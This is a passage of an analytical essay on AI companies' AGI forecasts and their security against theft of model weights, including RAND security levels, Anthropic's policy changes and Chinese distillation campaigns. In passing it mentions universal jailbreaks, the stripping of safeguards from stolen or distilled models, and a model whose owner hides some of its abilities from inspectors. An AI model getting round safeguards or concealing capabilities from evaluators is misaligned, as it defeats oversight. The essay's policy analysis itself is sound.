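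Convenient belief is harder to detect, because the believer says the same thing in public and in private. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at an International Monetary Fund meeting on 17 October 2026 to expect significant, rapid change. He thinks the world is in the early stages of the "singularity", a period of runaway technological change. Anthropic's prospectus followed nine days later. When Clark (2026) published the speech in his newsletter, as *Import AI 477*, he described himself as both narrating what is happening in AI and helping to cause it, and said he was trying to be clear about his "own culpability". Someone whose job had shaped his beliefs might volunteer that, though someone who didn't care about the truth would be unlikely to.

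### How the forecasts turned out

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He compared his own forecasts with those of AI researchers, the public, company leaders and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events), and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. If the developers' forecasts were only sales talk, most of them should have been far too optimistic. Todd was not neutral, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but many of the outcomes are easy to check.

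| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
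| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were bolder than most people's but still much too low. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were mostly the only group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months to arrive.

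Amodei's most famous forecast fits that rule, since he was right about the direction but roughly six months too early. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. When The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about the prediction in September, it gave it an "F". About seven months after Amodei spoke, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the figure was probably not true even inside Anthropic. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that AI probably did write 90 per cent or more of new lines of code. The blogger had saved the quotation expecting to laugh at it, and still found Amodei's remarks too facile.

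*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades high-profile public predictions, gives a less flattering record. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Amodei's forecast about code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five forecasts chosen for their high profile are a poor sample, but they are the kind that the public and investors hear.

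Todd's "almost everyone" is also too sweeping. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent. The actual score was 40.7 per cent. The median was also fairly close on most of the other tests, though it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which measures hacking ability.

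An accurate forecast does not prove that the forecaster was sincere, because someone can say whatever attracts investors and happen to be right. Executives can also help to make their forecasts come true. Amodei, for example, has some control over how much of Anthropic's code AI writes. A good record of forecasting test scores and revenue does not necessarily extend to forecasts of AGI, still less to estimates of the probability of human extinction, which nobody can score. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

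The record is strong evidence against the charge that the forecasts had no basis. They missed by only a few months while independent experts missed by years, which would be unusual for predictions invented for marketing. Bender's complaint about citations to the future was fair before the predicted advances had happened, but much of what was predicted in mathematics and programming has now happened.

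Lindsay's position has also become harder to defend. In November 2025 he put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. By AGI he meant a single system better than people in every area of thought, and no such system exists. But he expected machines to keep winning at specific tasks such as chess and go, and a year later AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

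Williams (2026) takes a more defensible sceptical position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He doubts that superintelligence will arrive, or change the world, as quickly as believers expect. But he rejects the comparison with Elizabeth Holmes, whose company sold blood tests that did not work, because AI plainly works in many fields. He adds that many well-informed people who don't work at AI companies expect superintelligence soon.

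This evidence fits convenient belief better than lying. The leaders' forecasts erred toward predicting too much too soon, which helps them raise money, but only slightly. In March 2025 Anthropic made its boldest forecast, telling the White House's science office that "we expect" powerful AI, able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* doubted this. By October 2026 Anthropic was calling early 2027 only "plausible", and was referring to automated or much faster research rather than powerful AI. A company that cared only about the effect of its words would have had little reason to soften them, although one about to publish a prospectus would have had a legal reason to be careful.

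## The case that developers believe it but do not secure their models accordingly

Someone can accept that the developers sincerely expect AGI soon and still accuse them of leaving it easy to steal. Most people who make this accusation expect powerful AI soon themselves, and several have worked for the companies or the White House. Their argument has five steps:

1. A model that can automate AI research or weapons research will be strategically decisive, so foreign governments will try hard to steal it.
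2. A thief who has enough chips needs only a file, the model's weights.
3. Security that can stop a leading state takes years to build.
4. A company that expects to have such a model must therefore start on that security well before the model exists.
5. The companies have not.

The argument holds even if AGI is uncertain. If a company sees a one-in-four chance of building a decisive model within three years, and would need longer than that to secure it, it can't wait to see whether the forecast is right before it starts. RAND made much the same argument in 2024. Its researchers wrote that if AI became much more capable within a few years, adequate security would require investments "starting today", well beyond what companies seemed likely to make.

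### Aschenbrenner's warning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in a series of essays in June 2024. He took the companies at their word about AGI, and thought their reported plans to spend trillions of dollars on chips made sense only if they believed in it. But he compared their security to that of an ordinary start-up.

He feared most that China would steal an automated AI researcher just as AI began to speed up its own development. Even if China had been well behind, it could put the copy to work at once and wipe out the American lead. American developers would then have no time for safety, because any pause would let China overtake them.

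Aschenbrenner didn't think the weights of 2024's models needed much protection from states, since a stolen GPT-4 would have done little for China. He was more worried about algorithmic secrets, because developers were already working out the methods AGI would depend on. He estimated that keeping those methods secret could be worth as much as ten times the computing power. But thousands of employees could learn the most important ones, and the companies did little to vet staff or separate projects.

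Some of what he asked for was fairly cheap. He estimated that only a few dozen people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, so the company could vet them and watch them closely. Trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Stopping a determined state would take far more, including isolated data centres guarded like military bases and staff with security clearances. He thought companies could manage that only with the government's help, so he could not blame them alone for lacking that protection.

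Aschenbrenner's historical example was the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. A German physicist made the same measurement the next year and got it wrong. With no published figure to check his result against, the Germans turned to heavy water, a choice Aschenbrenner believed had doomed their project. Secrecy can therefore matter years before a weapon exists, although Szilard had to restrain only a handful of physicists rather than companies with thousands of employees.

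Aschenbrenner also predicted that American developers would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders have little way to check whether he was right, because successful espionage rarely becomes public.

OpenAI had dismissed him in April 2024. He says he had written a memo the year before arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its main secrets, and that he received a formal warning for later sending it to members of the board. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking, because he had shared a document on safety planning with outside researchers. He says that the document contained nothing sensitive, and that OpenAI told him he would only have received a warning if not for the security memo.

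An OpenAI spokeswoman replied in July 2024 that Aschenbrenner's concerns about security had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. The public evidence doesn't settle which account of the dismissal is right. But his complaint had some basis. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article on the security of AI companies, recounts that in 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. OpenAI said it had dealt with that break-in and told its board before Aschenbrenner joined.

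### A former employee and two former officials

Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at Anthropic in 2022, when the security team was just him and one colleague, both part-time. He left that year and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), he guessed that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. He thought they would need SL5 because the most capable states were likely to make the leading AI companies priority targets.

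Ladish blamed incentives more than indifference. Companies want to protect valuable property, and he thought this might be enough to get them to SL3, or in a few cases SL4. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he admitted he had little basis for the figure. A company that spent that much would fall behind rivals that didn't.

He also credited Anthropic with progress. By the time of his talk, its security team had grown to a few dozen people and was due to double. Since the companies have done something, the charge has to be that they started too late or are doing too little for the models they expect to have.

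Former White House officials repeated that charge in December 2026. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies' spending on cybersecurity did not match what they say about risk, Faisal reports. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her as saying they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

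Brianna Rosen, who worked for the National Security Council and has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Unnamed sources had also put them at or just below that level, although Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments, which companies can't produce themselves.

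Neuberger's complaint tests the companies' sincerity more directly than Rosen's, because it is about money they could choose to spend. Rosen's is about results, which depend on the attacker as well as the company's effort. Neuberger's complaint would be stronger with figures, but Faisal gives none for either company's security budget.

Even governments with strong reasons to protect their secrets have failed to protect them. Ladish described how Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter by first breaking into less secure contractors. On the same day as Neuberger's and Rosen's criticism, the *New York Times* reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaching sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. If intelligence agencies can't reliably keep such hackers out, a breach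 at a company is weak evidence that the company isn't trying to prevent one.

### What the published plans promise

A company's plans are better evidence than its present defences, because a company that can't yet stop a state attacker can still say when and how it intends to. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined those plans in 2025 and concluded that the companies intended to have only SL3 or SL4 security for powerful AI. He thought they would need SL5 by the time AI made their staff about ten times as productive, which he estimated would roughly triple the pace of AI progress, since computing power also limits research.

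Anthropic was a partial exception because its policy at the time included a future standard for protecting weights against states, though it did not give the details. Stein-Perlman doubted that Anthropic was on course to meet that standard by 2027, when its chief executive expected AI to surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering.

Companies revise these policies often. The table gives the promises that the other four developers published in 2025.

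| Developer | Security promised | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "High" standard made up of general good practices, and a stricter "Critical" standard to follow later | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels from about SL2 to about SL4, with SL4 for AI that can fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | Those at the matching RAND level |
| Meta | Restricted access to its most dangerous models, with protection against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Not specified |
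| xAI | Standards sufficient to prevent theft of critical information about its models | A motivated attacker without state backing |

None of the four companies promised SL5. Only Google DeepMind tied its plans to RAND's security levels, and it called them recommendations. OpenAI and Meta did not specify which attackers their security should stop, so an outsider could not readily show that either had broken its promise. xAI said it already met its own standard, a claim Stein-Perlman found very implausible. He believed Google DeepMind's claim that it had reached SL2, but thought SL2 was too low for the models it already had.

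OpenAI's decision to put off defining its "Critical" standard looks riskier in hindsight, because a company that defines a standard only when it needs one has little time to meet it. Axios reported that by August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical capabilities in hacking.

Stein-Perlman's own demands were fairly modest. He did not think present models needed SL5, or that one company should adopt it alone. He wanted companies to prepare to switch to SL5 quickly, concentrating on work that AI would not soon be able to do for them. He also wanted each company to state publicly what security it would consider right if it had no competitors, and to admit when it fell short.

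### How Anthropic narrowed its promises

Anthropic has published the most detail about its commitments, so its changes to them are the easiest for outsiders to see. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began in 2023 with a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Until 2026 it set out those safeguards in "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), which are numbered differently from RAND's security levels. ASL-3 included security meant to stop most attackers who lacked a state's resources.

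On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 security had to stop. Previously, the only insiders it didn't have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. After the change, it didn't have to stop any insider a state had compromised, or any "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3. It had not determined that the model required ASL-3, but could not rule it out, and applied the standard as a precaution.

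Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic had changed the rule because it could not meet the old one. The timing fits, but Anthropic gave a different reason, recorded in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic's main concern at ASL-3 was that large numbers of people might get help with biological or chemical weapons from a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a "universal jailbreak", a trick that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that few employees could steal the weights.

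This reasoning has two problems. A thief could publish stolen weights, giving many people the model without safeguards. An outside hacker could also take over the computer or account of an employee with access, so weak protection against insiders can let in outsiders.

Critics and defenders of the change also disagreed about how many people it covered. The number is small if it includes only people authorised to handle the weights, but it could run to hundreds, some of them outside Anthropic, if it includes everyone with physical or digital access to the machines that process the weights. This matters to Rosen's criticism because RAND expects a company at SL3 to withstand insiders.

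Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. Version 3 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for models that can automate research.

For these models, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that theft of the weights, even by a leading state, would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It thinks this would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It also recommends controls on insiders that would apply even to a company's chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects and to log all critical AI development work so that AI can search the records for threats. It does not promise to reach SL4, and says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot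 commit to following them unilaterally".

The recommendation itself may be too weak. A state might make it a top priority to steal a model that could automate AI research, and stopping such an operation by a leading state requires SL5.

Anthropic still commits to delaying its models in some circumstances. It would delay if it had, or would soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it. That delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. If all its relevant competitors had strong safeguards, it would also delay until its own were at least as good.

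Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that neither rule covers the most likely situation, a close race against a company with weaker safeguards. In April, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other cases, but it did not promise to.

Mowshowitz's broader complaint is that Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong enough to count as a "strong argument". The old levels were supposed to bind the company, so that it would have to do something expensive or admit that it hadn't. He concludes that version 3 is a plan rather than a set of commitments, and that outsiders have to trust Anthropic to carry it out.

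But version 3 also does part of what Stein-Perlman had asked. Anthropic now states what it thinks every developer should do, and admits that it may not do all of it alone. It must also publish regular reports on its models' risks. Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports, but he admits in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he was wrong, because in the August 2026 report Anthropic disclosed alarming facts that it could have withheld. A company that wanted only to look safe would have had little reason to disclose them.

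### The companies' replies

Anthropic defends the looser wording by saying that precise promises worked badly. It found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid". It has also struggled to define when a model counts as automating AI research, and revised the definition in April and July 2026. A model now meets the definition if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes about twice as fast and automation is a likely cause.

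In Anthropic's example of what "twice as fast" means, computing power and the efficiency of methods each grow threefold in a normal year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

The July revision excludes a case in which AI makes research far faster than it would otherwise be, but other obstacles keep overall progress from accelerating. This is reasonable for detecting runaway progress but a poor guide to when a model is worth stealing, because a foreign government would care how much the model could add to its own research, even if progress at Anthropic looked steady.

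Anthropic could also have avoided much of this difficulty by promising to reach SL4 by a certain date, whatever its models could do by then. It is hard to define when a model becomes dangerous, but RAND has already described the attackers that a system at SL4 should stop.

The companies' reply about competition is more persuasive. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. OpenAI also reserved the right in its policy to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, though it promised to say so publicly and to remain more protective than that rival. Google DeepMind said in its policy that whether it adopted its own recommendations might depend on whether other developers did.

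The critics largely accept that competition is a problem. Ladish called it a "tragedy of the commons", and Rosen acknowledges that the measures she wants could slow the development of models. Stein-Perlman adds that a company can't easily prove how good its security is, so its rivals will suspect it of cutting corners even if it isn't. Aschenbrenner argued that the country would gain if every developer accepted some delay, because American companies working at 90 per cent of their speed would keep most of their lead, but would keep none of it if China stole everything. That is a good argument for rules that bind every developer, but a company that accepted the delay alone would still lose ground to its rivals.

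Still, better security does not always slow research. A company can vet the few people who know its most valuable methods, or pay for research into defences it will need later, without halting its work. Better security would also benefit the company directly, because a stolen model could help its competitors. Competition is therefore a better excuse for not adopting SL5 now than for failing to prepare for it.

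The companies have done some of this preparation. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, November 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from the intelligence services. Anthropic had already moved engineers to security work in the spring, and says it is investing heavily in defending against state attackers. These efforts are evidence against the claim that the companies ignore the danger, but they do not show that the defences will be ready in time.

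Finally, the companies can reply that today's models do not need SL5. Stein-Perlman agreed in 2025, and Aschenbrenner had thought much the same about the weights of 2024. Anthropic openly says that its present security is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer can stop them.

According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave several reasons to expect that securing its models will get harder. It is adding computers at providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. It is also closing off other ways to access the models' capabilities, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

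The security needs of present models would settle the matter only if a company could add security as soon as a model required it. Stein-Perlman thought reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. Anthropic says its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both are right, a company that had not begun serious work on SL5 by early 2025 could have such a model before it could afford to protect the model from the most capable states.

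## The case that preventing theft should not come first

Someone can expect AGI within a few years and still think a developer should spend its next dollar on something other than protecting its model weights. Few people who hold this view want poor security, but some think very strong security could make competition between states more dangerous. Others think rivals can get most of what they want without stealing weights, or that governments would use the threat of theft to justify measures that do more harm than theft. If any of them is right, modest spending on security is weak evidence that a company doesn't believe its own forecasts.

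### Why secure weights might encourage a race

A country that builds AGI first gains much less if a rival can copy the weights a month later, and the rival has less to fear from coming second. Strong security makes it matter more which country is first, so both have more reason to hurry.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to a country that alone possesses it, and nothing once a rival has stolen it. A crash programme would cost 30 and raise the country's chance of winning the race by 50 percentage points. If the probability of theft is 0.6, winning is worth 40 on average. The programme adds half of that, or 20, which is less than it costs, so racing is not worthwhile. If better security cuts the probability of theft to 0.1, winning is worth 90 and the programme adds 45, which is more than it costs, so racing becomes worthwhile.

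With these numbers, the country should race whenever the probability of theft is below 0.4. Cutting the probability from 0.6 to 0.45 wouldn't change the decision, because theft would still be too likely. Cutting it from 0.3 to 0.1 wouldn't either, because the country would already be racing. If the programme cost 15 instead of 30, the country should race even with a 0.6 probability of theft. So better security encourages racing only if it brings the probability of theft from above the threshold to below it, and nobody knows whether it would do that in reality.

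The example also assumes that theft destroys the prize. That assumption fits a government seeking a military lead, but not a company, because a foreign intelligence service that copies a model does not take away the company's customers. American developers have so far kept racing, committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, even though they apparently can't keep out a determined state.

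Some writers on AI safety also argue that theft could reduce the fear that drives countries to race. Suppose two countries have equally good models, but each sees a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead. If both consider falling behind disastrous, both will speed up, and each will go faster still when it notices the other doing so. Knowing how many nuclear warheads a rival has can prevent this kind of escalation, and stealing a rival's model would similarly reveal how good it is. On this view, it might be safest for every major power to have access to the others' models.

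But stealing a model's weights gives the thief a working model, whereas an inspector who counts a rival's warheads gains only information. If the model automates AI research, it also helps the thief build the next one, which a warhead does not do. Countries could instead let one another test their models through a controlled connection, without handing over the weights. However, the inspectors could not easily tell whether they were testing the best model, or whether its owner had hidden some of its abilities.

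### What a secure lead could buy

The main reply to the racing argument is that a country or company with a secure lead can be careful without falling behind. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it says would also help in discussing AI safety with Chinese experts.

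Theft could shrink the time available to the leading developer. Suppose the leader has a model that automates 90 per cent of AI research, and could use it to reach superintelligence in eight months at full speed. A rival with a fifth of the computing power then steals the model. The rival will probably need much longer than eight months, but neither side knows how long. The leader can't rule out that the rival will need only five, so it doesn't dare slow down.

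If the rival instead has to build its own version of the model, and that takes at least 12 months, the leader can count on 17 months. It could give half its computing power to safety research and finish in 16 months instead of eight, still before the earliest date it thinks the rival could.

The leader might instead continue at full speed and use its lead to gain power over everyone else. But Anthropic's safety policy does connect a lead to caution. If a competitor stole a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic would no longer have clear evidence that nobody would soon match it, and would lose one of its stated reasons to delay.

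The racing argument also leaves out timing. A company could build a model that greatly speeds up AI research before the company has strong security, mainly for commercial reasons. China could steal the model, and the US government could then protect the company's later models. Both countries would have a powerful research tool, and whichever won the race to build the next model could expect to keep it to itself. This situation is worse than either strong security from the start or weak security throughout, and a developer that puts off security work makes it more likely.

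Some sceptics doubt that a company can protect weights from a state if thousands of employees need access or the model serves customers over the internet. If they are right, stronger security would neither encourage a race nor preserve a lead, and the money would be better spent elsewhere. The argument that security encourages a race is a weaker reason to neglect it, and better supports combining security with some way for governments to learn what their rivals have.

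### Copying a model without stealing it

Rivals can also learn from an American model by distilling it, which requires only access to its answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale.

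According to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than acting on government orders. The agencies also called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

Some of the agencies' details are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 first came out in early 2025, and the models listed include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released after mid-2025. The mistake may be only in the dates, but it is a reason to want better evidence for the claim that Chinese developers depend mainly on distillation.

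The evidence that distillation happens on a large scale is stronger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the number of exchanges with Claude (a request and its answer) that the company attributed to each of five Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
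| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to who was distilling fastest. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, probably more than three times Moonshot's rate. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting these competitors, and outsiders can't check how it decided who was behind each account. Some of the exchanges may not have contributed to training, because Moonshot and DeepSeek were also passing their own customers' requests to Claude.

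A distilled model is usually an imperfect copy. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that foreign developers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). He also argued that the copies' abilities might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

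Even an imperfect copy can be dangerous. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. A company that spent heavily on protecting its weights but did little to prevent distillation could therefore still help others build a dangerous model.

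Some people who expect powerful AI soon give distillation priority. Anthropic said China had stayed close behind the United States through distillation and the evasion of export controls. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list several ways in which Chinese developers benefit from American work, including smuggled chips, espionage and employees who return to China. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and is comparatively easy to reduce.

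### What one Google engineer took

Employees can also steal valuable secrets other than a model's weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

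While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Prosecutors said its documents included plans to copy and improve Google's computing platform. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the other seven convictions, though he considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

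Ding was sentenced to a year minus a day in prison and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

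If Ding, a disorganised thief, could copy files for a year, a trained spy could probably do better. But his case is a weak argument for putting weight security second, because the same controls can protect both a company's methods and its models. Close monitoring of downloads and tighter limits on what each employee can read would have made Ding's theft harder, and would also make it harder for an insider to steal weights.

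### How far behind Chinese models are

The value of stolen weights also depends on how soon the thief could have built a similar model. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Other estimates vary with the model and the test. In May 2026 a US government testing centre judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening. The Decoder points out that an independent index showed a fairly constant gap, and suspects the centre of a political agenda.

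In July, Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said Chinese models might now be only two or three months behind. That same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive put Claude's lead at six to 12 months. 观察者网's *中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026) relays both estimates from American reporting. By September, a Mozilla report put China's open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

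These averages hide a large difference in hacking ability. In *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in British and American government tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. A state that wanted a hacking tool would therefore gain more from American weights than the overall gap suggests.

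Published comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released to the public. Including Anthropic's restricted models would make the American lead look larger. But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios for *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that China may have strong private models too. He called it "arrogant and foolish" to assume that Americans must have the best ones.

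If China is seven months behind the United States, stealing an ordinary commercial model saves it about seven months. By then, Chinese developers would have matched the stolen model on their own, but American developers would have built better models, so China would have to steal again to keep up. A model that could automate AI research would be worth more, because the thief could use it to improve on what it had stolen.

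### What stolen weights would add, and the chips they need

A state that stole a model's weights would have the whole model, including abilities that distillation might miss. It could remove the model's safeguards and use it in secret. Chinese users of American models, by contrast, risk exposing their work to the developer. For example, Anthropic saw surveillance data from someone it judged was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, because Moonshot had forwarded that user's requests to Claude. Anthropic would not see such requests if the user were running a stolen copy in a Chinese data centre.

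A state can also steal the weights of a model that it can't distil. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos, which is not available to the general public. Distillation is an easier way than theft to copy a model on public sale, but a rival can hardly distil a research model that only the developer's staff can use. So stopping distillation may be the right priority for today's commercial models, while preventing theft may be the right priority for an internal model that automates research.

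The size of Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of how many chips a thief would need to run a stolen model. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. American companies generally don't publish the size of their best models, so a stolen one might be larger or smaller.

Stored at one byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a chip widely used for AI, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them could just hold the file (2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 19.9). The thief would need more memory for the text the model is processing. A reasonable minimum would be 32 chips in four standard eight-chip servers, which would cost about a million dollars. Storing each parameter in half a byte would roughly halve the number of chips, perhaps with some loss of quality.

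Stolen weights can be dangerous even in the hands of a thief without a huge data centre. A large criminal group or any government could afford a smaller amount of computing power, which might be enough to search for software flaws or get help designing a weapon. Once the thief had a usable weapon design, it would no longer need the model.

A research workforce would need far more chips. If those 32 could run 100 AI agents at once, 10,000 agents would need 3,200, and training a better model would require many more. A thief with a fifth of the leader's computing power would take about five times as long to do the same research, if computing power were the only limit. Export controls on chips are meant to keep China at that kind of disadvantage. But AI agents doing research might find methods that need less computing power, in which case the shortage would protect the leader less over time.

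### What fear of losing could justify

Another objection is that governments might take extreme measures if they accept that theft of AGI would be catastrophic. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) responded to Aschenbrenner's claim that the free world's survival depended on reaching superintelligence first. He warned that leaders who expect a decisive contest within a few years can justify almost anything. They might nationalise AI companies, restrict foreign researchers or ban some large models. He compared this with the anti-communist "red scares" that ruined people's lives in the United States, and with the fear of communism spreading from country to country that helped lead to the Vietnam War.

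Kannegieter thought there was probably much more time. He argued that language models could not reason, and cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that work like their own would be automated by 2060. This part of his case is weaker now, given what AI has since done in mathematics and in OpenAI's own research.

His warning about drastic measures does not depend on AGI being far off. A government could be wrong about the date by only five years and still find it hard to return a nationalised company to its owners or win back the scientists it had driven away. Ordinary security doesn't have this drawback, because a company that limits who can copy its weights can relax the limits later, and will have protected valuable property in the meantime.

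Secrecy can also concentrate power. If only a few officials and executives know what the best model can do, few people can object when someone misuses it. Some people who worry about an AI-assisted coup would rather have several AGI projects than one guarded by a single government. But theft is a poor way to spread power, because the stolen model would probably go to another government or a criminal group. Some security measures, such as the insider controls that Anthropic recommends, can also restrain a company's own leaders. A government could combine tight protection of weights with independent inspection of how a company uses them.

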